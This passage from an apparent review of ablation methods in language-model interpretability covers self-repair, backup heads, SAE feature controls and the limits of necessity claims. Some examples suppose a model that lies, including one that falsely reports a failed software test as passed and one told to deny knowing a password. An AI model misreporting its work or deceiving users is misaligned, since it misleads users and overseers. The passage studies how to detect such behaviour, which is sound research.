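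Ahmad and colleagues found further support in the weights. Units whose input weights align more closely with the direction the core writes in tend to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. This alignment predicts the size of a unit's effect in the intact model about equally well, so it isn't specific to repair.

When the experimenters swapped the outputs of two name movers in the names task, seven of the ten later heads also followed the law, all with negative slopes. Earlier researchers had identified the head with by far the steepest slope as one that suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. Another head had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the experimenters also swapped the suppressing head's output. None of the twelve heads that the swap could not reach had a reliable slope.

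These results come from one true/false task, measured at a single token, and one name-completion task. The ratio of counterweights to relays isn't a general estimate, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "lie". The law holds only for doses between −1 and 1. The response levels off outside that range, and zero ablation can easily be a dose outside it.

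### Opposition or backup

The two-component example can be compared with a network in which damage recruits a backup. In both networks below, the first component adds 10.

| Second component | Output, nothing removed | First removed | First removed, second held at its original value | Second removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always subtracts six tenths of the first | 4 | 0 | −6 | 10 |
| Adds 6 only if the first is missing | 10 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

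Removing the first component lowers the output by 4 in both networks, or by 10 if the second is held at its original value. Removing only the second component distinguishes the networks, because the output rises by 6 if that component was opposing the first and stays the same if it was an inactive backup.

If later components already opposed the first component before the ablation, the loss of 4 correctly measures what the first component adds to the intact model, including its effects on later components. A small loss then means that the first component is active but later components cancel most of its signal.

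Consider an output of 10 that comes entirely from one component in the intact model. If ablating that component activates a backup that was inactive on this input and now supplies 6, the output falls by only 4. That loss correctly predicts the effect of removing the component, but it understates how much the component contributes in the intact model. Disabling the behaviour requires removing the backup as well.

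The sign of γ doesn't distinguish these cases. A negative slope means that a unit's contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, whether the unit opposes the verdict less or supports it more. The steepest counterweights in the four models oppose the right verdict from the start. But one attention direction in Mistral supports it by about 0.22 logits in the original model, according to the fitted line, and by about 0.39 when the core has its partner's value, so it looks more like a backup that was already partly active.

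The backup name movers in GPT-2 are similar. Their combined contribution was positive before Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, and it roughly tripled afterwards. This counts only direct contributions, while Ahmad and colleagues measured total effects. Overall, there is better evidence that later units respond smoothly, through connections already in the weights, than that all self-repair is a release of opposition.

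It is unclear why a model would have backups. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. When they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups started to copy names too. They consider the idea speculative, partly because some other kinds of head don't seem to have backups.

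### Repair in small and large models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the release of suppression and the response of other components in the same experiments. They zeroed heads that retrieve the right name in the names task, then split the result into

H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution that the ablation removed, and H is the measured fall in the logit difference. R is the reduction in suppression by heads already known to suppress the predicted name. B is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of the final normalization.

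When Gupta and colleagues removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits: 0.32 from reduced suppression, 0.51 from the other components and 0.14 from normalization. The known suppressing heads therefore accounted for only about a third of the repair. Gupta and colleagues call the other components' share the backup response, but it would also include any neurons that merely subtract less, so the split doesn't show how much of the repair came from true backups.

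The amount of repair depended strongly on model size. When an ablation removed a contribution of 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M restored about 0.55, leaving the logit difference slightly higher than before, while Pythia-12B restored only about 0.12. The larger model repaired less partly because it had less suppression to release. Before the ablation, the suppressing heads subtracted about 1.1 logits in the 410M model and 0.2 in the 12B model.

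Gupta and colleagues also prevented some of the responses by holding the responding heads at their original outputs. The table gives the results, in logits, for four of the six Pythia models. A negative loss means the logit difference rose.

| Model | Contribution removed | Loss, all heads free to respond | Loss, backup heads held | Loss, backup and suppressing heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
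| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the two smaller models, an ordinary ablation would make the removed heads look useless, but the loss is close to their full contribution when neither group of heads can respond. In the 12B model, holding the backup heads fixed increased the loss by 0.30 logits, even though the net response of the attention heads was only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that responses spread over many heads may partly cancel in the net figure.

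These differences make it risky to compare ablation effects between models. A larger effect in a larger model may mean that the component contributes more, or only that the rest of the network compensates less. So far the trend has been observed on one task, with templated prompts, though a second model family showed a similar trend when the researchers compressed the heads instead of removing them.

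### Removing several parts at once

Redundancy appears only when the experimenter removes the redundant parts together. Two components interact if the effect of removing both differs from the sum of their separate effects. In the max example, the separate effects are 0 and the joint effect is −10, so the interaction is −10.

Testing all combinations of components quickly becomes infeasible. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and more than 10⁴³ sets in all. An SAE with 300 active features on a token gives 44,850 pairs and about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ sets of ten. Each set would need a separate run for every prompt. Testing only pairs isn't enough, because if the output is max(a, b, c) and all three are equal, removing any two changes nothing.

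Gong and colleagues reduce the cost by asking a narrower question, which is what becomes important once a known set of components is gone. Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures the effect of ablating a candidate in the intact model and again after removing the known set S. The candidate's score is

size of its effect with S removed − size of its effect with S present

The size is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its original probability, averaged over prompts. In the max example, ablating b has no effect while a is present but lowers the output by 10 once a is gone, so b gets a high score.

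No score based only on a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can always tell an inactive backup from an irrelevant component. For example, suppose the output is the larger of a and b, where a is 10 and b is 9. Then b is a backup for a, but its gradient and the effect of ablating it are both zero, as they would be for an irrelevant component. So ranking components by gradient can't reliably identify backups, even though it works well for predicting the effects of single ablations.

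Gong and colleagues tested the method on the names task by removing the three name movers and ranking the other 141 heads. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking would average 0.5.

| Ranking method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
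| Size of each head's effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in that effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

The result depended on which heads were removed. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths gave an average AUC of 0.40. Normalization didn't explain the result, because holding its divisors at their original values raised the AUC to 0.983.

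The test is partly circular because earlier researchers identified the backup heads by how their contributions changed after the same kind of ablation. A better check is whether the heads the method selects do the repairing. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues held the eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.90. Doing the same with eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation.

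The evidence from other settings is weaker. Scores agreed in direction with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to an incomplete circuit for continuing repeated sequences always worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the heads next in line for that task in only five.

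Conditional co-ablation needs only two runs per candidate on each prompt, plus two shared runs, because it measures the combined effect of a candidate's interactions with the known set. It doesn't show which member of the set the candidate backs up. Interactions with opposite signs can also cancel, so a candidate with a low score may still interact with members of the set.

### What is known about SAE features

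These repair experiments concern layers, attention heads, neurons and directions taken from the model's weights; none ablated an SAE feature. McGrath and colleagues listed a Hydra effect for features as an open question in 2023, and no study seems to have tested for one directly yet.

Self-repair after feature ablation is nevertheless likely. Later heads and neurons receive only the edited activation, so they respond to the change whether it came from ablating a head or a feature. Subtracting a feature can also reduce the norm of the residual stream, which would trigger the same rescaling. The amount of repair is harder to predict, because a single feature may be a much smaller part of the activation than a head's output.

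Split features add a form of redundancy that needs no response from later layers, since ablating one leaves the others in place. Ablating features together can have large effects. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), ablating nine selected features together, with the error term kept, cut a model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on a task it learns from examples in its prompt. Ablating nine other features with similar frequency and strength left accuracy at 93.6% on average. This shows that the task depends on the selected set, but testing whether those nine features back one another up requires comparing the joint effect with the effects of ablating each feature alone.

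Conditional co-ablation could be applied to features with little change. With 300 active features on a token, it would take about 600 runs per prompt instead of the 44,850 needed to test every pair. But researchers have to choose a first feature to remove, and single ablations don't identify one when several features are equally redundant. They would then have to choose it by its label or its direct contribution to the answer's logit.

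## Measuring the effect and comparing it with controls

After choosing what to remove and what to replace it with, researchers have to measure the change in the output and decide what to compare it with. Almost any edit to an activation changes the output a little, and a large edit can damage everything the model does. Huang encountered these problems in an audit of attention heads in GPT-2 small, which has only 144 heads, using two artificial tasks. The lessons also apply to SAE features, but features need extra care because there are so many of them and they differ widely in how often and how strongly they are active.

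### Checking that the edit removes the right thing

The audit began with a mistake in an existing program for ablating attention heads. Each of the twelve heads in a GPT-2 layer produces a block of 64 numbers. The layer joins the blocks into a list of 768 numbers and multiplies it by a matrix, the output projection, so that every head can contribute to every number in the result. The program set a block of 64 numbers to zero after this multiplication instead of before it. This removed part of every head's contribution and left most of the intended head's contribution in place.

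Suppose a layer has two heads that output 4 and 1, and the projection turns these into their sum and difference, (5, 3). Removing the first head should leave (1, −1). Setting the first number of (5, 3) to zero instead gives (0, 3), which still depends on the first head and has lost part of the second head's contribution.

Across the 144 heads, the effects Huang measured with the faulty program had a correlation of 0.057 with those from a corrected version, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again had no heads in common. The faulty program still produced a ranking of heads, so the error was not obvious from its results. Huang's code now runs tests before each experiment to confirm that the edit zeroes only the chosen head's block and that undoing the edit restores the original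 output.

Similar tests are easy to write for SAE features. Ablating an empty set of features should leave the output exactly as it was, but the output will change if the code drops the error term. Ablating one feature should change the activation by −zⱼdⱼ, which is zero where the feature is inactive. Researchers should also confirm that the SAE reconstructs activations as well as its developers reported. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, found that including the special token at the start of each text changed the explained variance of a public SAE from 0.863 to −3.5. A negative value means the reconstruction is worse than using the average activation every time.

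### Measures with room to move

In the copying task, GPT-2 reads four words followed by the first three again, and should continue with the fourth. In the arithmetic task, it has to add two numbers between 1 and 20. It got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and none of the arithmetic prompts. Because arithmetic accuracy was already zero, no ablation by Huang could lower it. Copying accuracy could fall only if an ablation changed the model's top prediction.

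Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer in nats (units of the natural logarithm). The average on copying was −0.83 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%. Ablating one of the five selected heads lowered it by 0.412 nats on average. That multiplies the probability by about 0.66, which would reduce 44% to 29%. At 29%, the correct answer can easily still be the most likely one, in which case accuracy would not change.

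But log-probability also falls when a model becomes less certain without changing how it ranks the candidate words. If three words have logits of 4, 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 87%. Halving all three logits lowers this to 67% but leaves the order the same. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) found that some interventions on image classifiers raised the average log-probability of the correct class but lowered accuracy.

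A third measure is the correct class's rank among all the classes, which rescaling the logits doesn't affect. Rank can show damage even when accuracy is 0%, because the right answer can drop from 50th place to 200th. Like accuracy, though, it doesn't change as long as the right answer stays first. If log-probability falls but rank and accuracy don't change, either the model has become less confident or the damage was too small to change the order.

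### Which token to measure at

An SAE feature may be active at hundreds of tokens in a dataset, but researchers often measure its effect only where its activation is strongest. Noël points out that the choice of token then depends on the SAE, because the SAE computes the activations. Two SAEs with nearly the same feature can therefore give different results simply because the researcher measured them at different tokens.

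To test this, Noël trained six SAEs for each of two Gemma models. They started from the same random values and differed in one training choice each, so that an entry in one dictionary corresponded to the same entry in the others. Two SAEs had the same token for a feature 13.9% of the time in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 3.5% by chance, and 11.3% of the time in Gemma-3-1B. Agreement fell as the dataset grew, because more text contains more candidate tokens.

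When effects were measured at tokens chosen separately for each SAE, differences between SAEs in the effects of particular features accounted for 7.6% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B and 11.9% in Gemma-3-1B. When all six SAEs used the same tokens, these shares fell to about 0% and 2.4%. A different rule for choosing the shared tokens gave 6.3% in Gemma-3-1B, so the improvement there is less certain. The comparison also covers only features that were active in all six SAEs at a common token, and Noël trained these SAEs on far less text than public SAEs were trained on. The selected tokens also differed between public SAEs. Even when features from two of them had almost identical directions, their tokens matched at most about 60% of the time.

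The choice of token matters within a single SAE too. In one analysis of Gemma-2-2B, differences between tokens accounted for 67.4% of the variance, more than differences between features and between SAEs combined. A feature's strength and its position in the text explained almost none of this. Measuring each feature at only one token can therefore rank features unreliably. It is safer to measure at many tokens, report how much the effect varies, and use the same tokens when comparing SAEs.

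### Selecting and testing on separate prompts

Huang split 200 copying prompts in half, chose the five heads with the largest effects on the first half, and measured those heads again on the second. The first-half measurements alone would make the selected heads look more important than they are. Suppose 1,000 features have no effect, but random variation between prompts gives each measurement an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 logits. The largest measured effect will typically be about 0.32 logits, but the same feature's effect will average zero on new prompts.

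In Huang's experiment this kind of error was small. The rank correlation between the heads' effects on the two halves was 0.974, and the 0.412 nats comes from the second half. But both halves used the same template with different words, so the test doesn't show that the heads matter for other kinds of copying. Researchers choosing among thousands of SAE features have far more chances to select one by luck. They should also choose the layer, the replacement value and the measure before looking at the test prompts.

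Running many tests can also produce false positives by chance. If none of the 208 ablation tests by Cho and colleagues had involved a real effect, a 5% threshold would still have produced about ten positive results. The 178 positive results they reported had passed a standard correction that limits the expected share of false positives among such results.

### Comparing with other heads

An effect of 0.412 nats is hard to interpret without knowing what ablating other heads does. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model. Another 1,000 sets had the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set but contained none of the selected heads. Matching the layers matters because four of the five selected heads were in the first two layers, where ablation might be more damaging in general.

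| Average effect of ablating one head, in nats | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads, copying | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads, copying | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) |
| Heads from the same layers, copying | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.054 (−0.017 to 0.128) |
| Selected heads, copying minus arithmetic | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Random heads, copying minus arithmetic | 0.011 (−0.130 to 0.163) | 0.023 (−0.159 to 0.222) |

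The ranges in brackets contain the middle 90% of the control sets. To express the comparison as a p-value, Huang counted how many of the B control sets had an effect at least as large as the selected set's. If that number is k, then

p = (k + 1)/(B + 1)

None of the 1,000 random sets reached 0.412 nats, so p = (0 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.001. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the selected set as one of the draws and keeps the p-value above zero. The layer-matched sets gave the same result.

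The formula also shows how many control sets a study needs. The nine-feature ablation in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* had 20 matched control sets, so p could not be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048, however large the effect. The size of the gap is more informative than p here, because accuracy was about 75 points lower than under the control ablations, where it varied by only about 4 points.

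A low p-value in this test shows that the differences between heads are real, but heads that damage every task equally would also produce one. Huang selected the five heads because they had the largest effects, so they were bound to beat random heads on new prompts as long as the ranking was stable. Huang also ablated the heads one at a time and averaged the results, so the test doesn't measure the effect of ablating all five together.

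### Matching features for frequency and strength

Random controls are even easier to beat with SAE features. *Decodability is Not Causality* compared its selected features with random sets of the same size and describes no other matching. Suppose an SAE has 16,000 features, of which 80 are active on a typical token. A random set of 16 features contains 0.08 active features on average, so ablating it usually changes nothing. Almost any set of active features would look important by comparison.

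Control features therefore need to be active about as often as the selected ones, preferably on the same prompts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compares the accuracy scores of one quarter of an SAE's features with those of the rest, and shows how to match the two groups. It ranks the features by how often they are active and pairs each feature in the first group with one of similar rank in the second that is not already paired. If none is close enough, it leaves the feature out.

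| Largest permitted difference in rank | Features matched | Remaining difference in frequency | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | – | 0.715 | −1.59 points |
| 20 percentile points | 86.2% | 0.165 | −2.00 points |
| 10 percentile points | 69.6% | 0.080 | −2.07 points |
| 5 percentile points | 55.2% | 0.034 | −2.45 points |

The third column gives the difference between the groups' average frequencies, divided by the typical spread. Stricter matching almost eliminates this difference but discards nearly half the features, so the result may not hold for the original group. The gap in accuracy grew as the match improved, which is good evidence that frequency did not cause the gap. The two groups could still differ in other ways, such as how many of their features respond to grammar.

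Two groups of features matched only for frequency can still differ greatly in the size of the edits made by ablating them. Noël compared an SAE's rarest features with equally rare features from a random dictionary, measuring effects by the KL divergence between the model's original and ablated outputs. The trained features' effects were typically 0.68 times as large as the random ones'. After Noël divided each effect by the length of the edit, the trained features' effects were 1.69 times as large. Both differences were statistically significant, so which group appeared to have larger effects depended on whether the analysis accounted for edit size.

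The raw effect measures how much the model changes when the feature is removed, while the effect divided by the edit's length is closer to a measure of how sensitive the model is to the feature's direction. Dividing by length only partly corrects for the edit's size, because the KL divergence for small edits grows roughly with the square of their length.

Choosing controls with edits of similar size avoids the need for a formula. Cho and colleagues required a control feature's average strength to be within a factor of two of the selected feature's. They also checked that the difference remained among the weakest quarter of features, where strength was least likely to explain it. For sets of features, researchers need to match the length of the combined edit. Two features with a strength of 3 give an edit of length 6 if their directions are the same, but about 4.2 if the directions are at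 right angles.

Controls drawn from the same SAE as the selected features come from the same layer. If the selected features span several layers, each control set needs to match the number selected from each layer, as in Huang's layer-matched sets. Otherwise, features in late layers, which tend to affect the output more directly, may stand out only because of their layer.

### Controls with exactly the same size

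Another approach is to apply a scrambled version of the same edit. Kousar and Zia did this with MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba blocks. They replaced one block's output at a time with its mean, which adds some vector Δ to the residual stream. For the control, they shuffled the numbers in Δ before adding it. If Δ is (3, 0, −4), the control might be (−4, 3, 0), which also has a length of 5 and is added at the same place. A second control kept the numbers in order but flipped some of their signs.

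In the smallest model, the most damaging ablation lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points on 50,000 images. Shuffled edits to the same block lowered accuracy by 1.29 points on average, so most of the damage seems to reflect how sensitive the network is to edits in that block. A researcher using a standard analysis without this control would have concluded that the block was the most important one. Averaged over all twelve blocks, the effects of real and shuffled edits on accuracy differed by less than 0.02 points.

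The test can detect differences between real ablations and their controls. In two classifiers without Mamba blocks, DeiT-Small and Swin-T, some real ablations did up to 4.2 and 1.0 points more damage than their controls, respectively. The differences in MambaVision are small partly because it lost only 0.34 points on average when a block was ablated, compared with 2.10 in DeiT-Small and 1.66 in Swin-T. Relative to the total damage, the part that depended on content was about as large in MambaVision as in Swin-T, but much smaller than in DeiT-Small.

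A control needs more than one shuffle. For the first block of Swin-T, the real ablation did 1.65 points more damage than a single shuffled control, but only 0.32 points more than the average of ten. Testing blocks separately can also miss their combined effect. Removing all six attention blocks from the smallest MambaVision did 20.6 points of damage, while shuffled edits that kept the blocks' changes aligned with one another did 7.8.

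Shuffling an SAE feature's direction would be a weaker control. As an earlier section described, GPT-2 is less sensitive to random directions than to those in which its activations naturally vary. Removing a feature could therefore have a larger effect than the shuffled edit just because the feature lies along a natural direction, whatever it represents. Shuffling can also disrupt the model too much, because it can move large values into coordinates that are normally small. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled edit caused a drop of 10.1 points and the real one a drop of 1.4. A fairer control might subtract a vector of the same length along the direction of another feature active on the same token.

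### Damage to unrelated tasks

Testing whether an ablation affects one behaviour or everything requires a second task, because even the best-matched control features can't show this. Huang subtracted the selected heads' effect on arithmetic from their effect on copying and got 0.139 nats. The effect on arithmetic was about 0.27 nats, or two thirds of the effect on copying. The p-value was 0.078, which means that 77 of the 1,000 random sets had a difference at least as large.

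Huang committed in advance to a single larger run with 500 prompts per task and to reporting it whatever the outcome, which ruled out adding data until the result became significant. The difference fell to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. The selected heads still had larger effects on copying than both kinds of control. In DistilGPT2 the effect was specific to copying, with a difference of 0.492 nats (p = 0.001), so the method can detect specificity.

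The arithmetic task is a weak control because GPT-2 never got it right. A lower log-probability for the correct sum may only mean that the model assigns lower probability to numbers in general, not that it has become worse at adding. A better control is a task that the model can do, with a similar format and similar starting accuracy. For a feature thought to represent a city's country, researchers could ask the model for the city's language, and its answer should stay the same after the ablation. They could also measure the loss on ordinary text to detect wider damage.

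Researchers need to test the difference between an ablation's effects on the target and control tasks. Finding a significant effect only on the target task isn't enough, because the two effects may be almost the same size. Researchers also need to compare this difference with the same difference for control features, because some tasks are easier to disrupt than others.

### When the output stops making sense

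Behaviours such as deception appear in whole answers, which researchers often grade with another language model. If ablation damages the model being tested, it may produce text that the grader wasn't designed to judge. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* that incoherent text inflated an automated safety judge's scores, and that some apparent advantages of sparse features disappeared when they were compared with fairer baselines.

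The error can also make an ablation look beneficial. Suppose a model gives false answers to 40 of 100 questions. After an ablation it gives 10 false answers, but another 60 are gibberish. The rate of false answers has fallen from 40% to 10% overall, but it is 25% among the 40 readable answers. The questions that got readable answers may also have been easier from the start, so researchers should compare those answers with the original model's answers to the same questions. They should also report the share of gibberish answers for both the ablation and its matched controls.

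## Why a necessary feature may not be the mechanism

Suppose researchers ablate a feature labelled "deception" and the model gives fewer false answers. Suppose also that the answers stay readable, ablating matched control features has much smaller effects, unrelated tasks hardly change, and a second team gets the same result on new prompts. The researchers can then reasonably conclude that the model's false answers depend on the feature. But they still don't know which inputs it made a difference on, whether it helps determine that an answer is false, or whether "deception" is the right name for it.

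### Average effects and single inputs

In the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal to illustrate Pearl's three levels. A classifier that predicts refusals from a layer's activations is evidence only of association. At the level of intervention, replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, on average over a set of prompts. This shows that the replacement affects refusal in the conditions tested, but not that the layer contains the whole refusal mechanism or that the effect would hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals).

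The counterfactual level concerns one input. If a jailbreak succeeded, researchers can ask what change to the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt. The answer applies to that run, and extending it to other prompts requires further assumptions.

Causal necessity is a counterfactual claim about a single input. Most ablation studies, though, report an average over inputs, which can hide large differences between them. In the invented example below, the score is the logit of a false answer minus the logit of the true one, so a positive score means the model answers falsely.

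| Input | Score before ablation | Score after ablation | Change | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −3.0 | −4.0 | False | True |
| B | 5.0 | 1.5 | −3.5 | False | False |
| C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | False | False |
| D | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | False | False |
| E | −1.0 | 0.5 | +1.5 | True | False |
| Average | 2.0 | 0.8 | −1.2 | | |

The feature is necessary for the false answer only on input A. On B it contributes without being necessary, on C and D it makes no difference, and on E removing it produces a false answer. The average score falls by 1.2, which suggests that the feature promotes false answers, even though the model gives four false answers out of five both before and after the ablation.

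Some published results are detailed enough to separate these cases. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, the model answered every test prompt correctly before the ablation, so its accuracy afterward is the share of prompts for which the ablated features were not necessary. On a task of copying random words, ablating five features from one SAE left accuracy at 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for matched controls. The drop was statistically significant (p < 10⁻³⁰⁰), but the features were necessary on only 4.3% of the prompts. On a rule-following task, ablating twenty features from a different type of SAE changed the answer on 82.1% of prompts.

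A researcher can run a model twice on the same prompt, once with the feature and once without it. If the computation has no randomness, the two runs differ only because of the ablation. A doctor can't make the same comparison, because one patient can't receive a drug and a placebo at the same moment. Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable, which seems too pessimistic for a simple ablation.

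The pessimism is more justified in two other respects. First, "without the feature" has no single meaning, because the result depends on the replacement value and on whether later components are free to respond. Joshi and colleagues similarly say that a claim of necessity has to specify what stays fixed. Second, the two runs provide an answer only for the prompt tested.

Researchers often word their claims more strongly than this. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. About half allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported. This figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may use only by convention.

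### Enabling conditions

A feature can be necessary on every input and still have nothing to do with the choice researchers are studying. Suppose a model tells a user, in English, that a failed software test has passed. After researchers ablate a feature for writing in English, the model writes in French. If they count only false statements in English, the count falls to zero, even though the model may be making the same false claim in French. The English feature is an enabling condition, because every statement in English requires it, whether true or false.

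A control task would catch this mistake, because the ablation would also remove true statements in English. Other enabling conditions are harder to notice. Suppose a model has instructions to deny knowing a password, and one of its features responds to mentions of passwords. Ablating that feature might stop the denial because the model no longer recognises what the user is asking about. It might also leave the model's answers to all other questions unchanged, so the effect would be large and specific to this lie. But if the model had instructions to reveal the password, the same ablation would stop the honest answer.

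The best comparison therefore changes only whether the model lies. Researchers can collect pairs of prompts with the same language, topic and question, where the model lies on one and tells the truth on the other. Mean ablation over these prompts can then help separate the two kinds of feature. It leaves the password feature unchanged if that feature is equally strong on every prompt. But if another feature is strong on the lies and inactive on the truthful answers, mean ablation removes that difference. If this also makes the model's lies and truthful answers more alike, the feature carries information that distinguishes them. Even then, earlier layers may already have determined whether the model lies, and the feature may only pass on the result.

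Whether an enabling condition counts as part of the mechanism depends on what the researchers want to explain. The English feature helps explain why the model wrote in English rather than French, but not why it made a false claim rather than a true one.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this kind of reasoning on a machine that engineers fully understand. They applied common neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and game consoles. In one experiment, they disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time by forcing each into its "on" state, then checked whether the chip could still start the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. A game counted as failing to start if the chip didn't draw its first frame.

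| Games lost | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, but this doesn't affect the argument.

The 186 transistors are parts of simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. A researcher who knew nothing about processors might still conclude that some of them are "Donkey Kong transistors", which Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". Donkey Kong and Space Invaders differ in their programs, which the chip reads from memory one instruction at a time. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that uses a certain instruction while starting up, the transistors for that instruction will be necessary for Donkey Kong but not the other two, though a fourth game might also need them.

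Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram, could remove any transistor cleanly, and worked with a system that always behaves the same way, so this mistake didn't come from noise or missing data. Each result was correct about whether a game needed a given transistor. The error would be to conclude that a transistor's function is to run a particular game because that game needs it.

The counts also depend on how Jonas and Kording ran the experiment. A transistor stuck "on" can send signals that the working chip wouldn't, so forcing transistors off instead might give different counts. A transistor that a game needs only after the first frame would count as unnecessary.

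A transistor may be too small a unit to compare with an SAE feature. Many features respond to something a person can name, so a feature may be more like a register, where the chip holds a number while working with it. But disabling a register wouldn't show which calculations use its number either. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that removing larger pieces, such as the console's graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, though they don't consider this to be understanding.

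They suggest making the chip repeat a single operation so that the effect of removing a transistor is easier to interpret. Researchers can do something similar with language models by choosing prompts that require only one step of a longer task. In the Kobe Bryant example, they could ask for the capital of California directly and check whether ablating the California feature has the same effect.

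### An effect does not confirm a label

Ablating a feature changes the output by the same amount whether the feature's label is "deception", "role-play" or just a number. A large effect therefore shows that the feature matters to the output, but we need other evidence to determine what it represents.

*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether features labeled as reasoning features really represent reasoning. Researchers usually find these features by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with those on ordinary text. But step-by-step solutions contain more phrases such as "wait" and "let us", so a feature that only detects these phrases can look like a reasoning feature.

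Ma and colleagues studied 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset. In each, they took the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning text and web text. For every feature, they found the words that activated it most strongly and inserted a few of them into texts without reasoning. This made between 45% and 90% of the features in each configuration significantly more active.

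This range includes small increases. Ma and colleagues also classified each feature by its strongest result among several ways of inserting words, which makes a positive result more likely. In the 14 configurations they report in most detail, 23% to 66% of features had a large increase, which is still a high proportion for features that supposedly represent reasoning.

For features that did not respond to inserted words, Ma and colleagues used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples. It generated a hypothesis about what each feature detected, then wrote texts without reasoning that might activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that might not. One of the texts without reasoning was a complaint about a noisy coffee machine, written in the style of thinking aloud. After up to ten rounds per feature, Gemini classified none of the 248 features it examined as a genuine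 reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases such as "We are given".

To pass this strict standard, a feature had to be active on reasoning in any wording and inactive on text that merely sounded like reasoning. No feature passed, but it is hard to know how surprising that is without showing that a feature known to deserve its label passes the same search. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features that researchers select by activation. A model could represent reasoning across many features, or in features that mix reasoning with style. In the conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, they advise caution about claims that a single feature represents reasoning.

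They also offer a possible explanation for why SAEs favour simple cues. Suppose an activation contains a cue with strength 1 along one direction, and reasoning content with the same total length spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, with 0.1 along each. Let the dictionary contain all 101 directions. With a sparsity penalty weight of λ = 0.4, the best strength for each feature is its original value minus λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. The cue feature keeps a strength of 0.8, while all 100 reasoning features go to zero and their content ends up in the error term. Real SAEs also have to learn their directions, so this example shows only how the sparsity penalty could produce the bias.

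Ma and colleagues tested whether these features deserve to be called reasoning features, not whether the model uses them. Their small steering experiment suggests that some of them can have large effects. When they steered Gemma-3-12B with three of the top features, one at a time, its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They describe the effects as minimal or slightly harmful, but the first two drops are large. They added each feature at twice the highest strength they had recorded for it on reasoning text, which may simply have damaged the model. A researcher who assumed these were reasoning features could easily have taken the drops as confirmation.

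### The same feature in different contexts

A label also suggests that a feature does roughly the same thing wherever it is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* tested one version of this assumption in July 2026. The experimenters removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active and measured how much every logit at the answer position changed relative to the full reconstruction.

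They then checked whether the changes from different contexts pointed in the same direction. For example, suppose ablating a copying feature lowers the logit of "apple" by 2 in one context and the logit of "car" by 2 in another. On average, each word's logit falls by 1, but neither context shows that pattern. The two changes, (−2, 0) and (0, −2), have a cosine similarity of 0.

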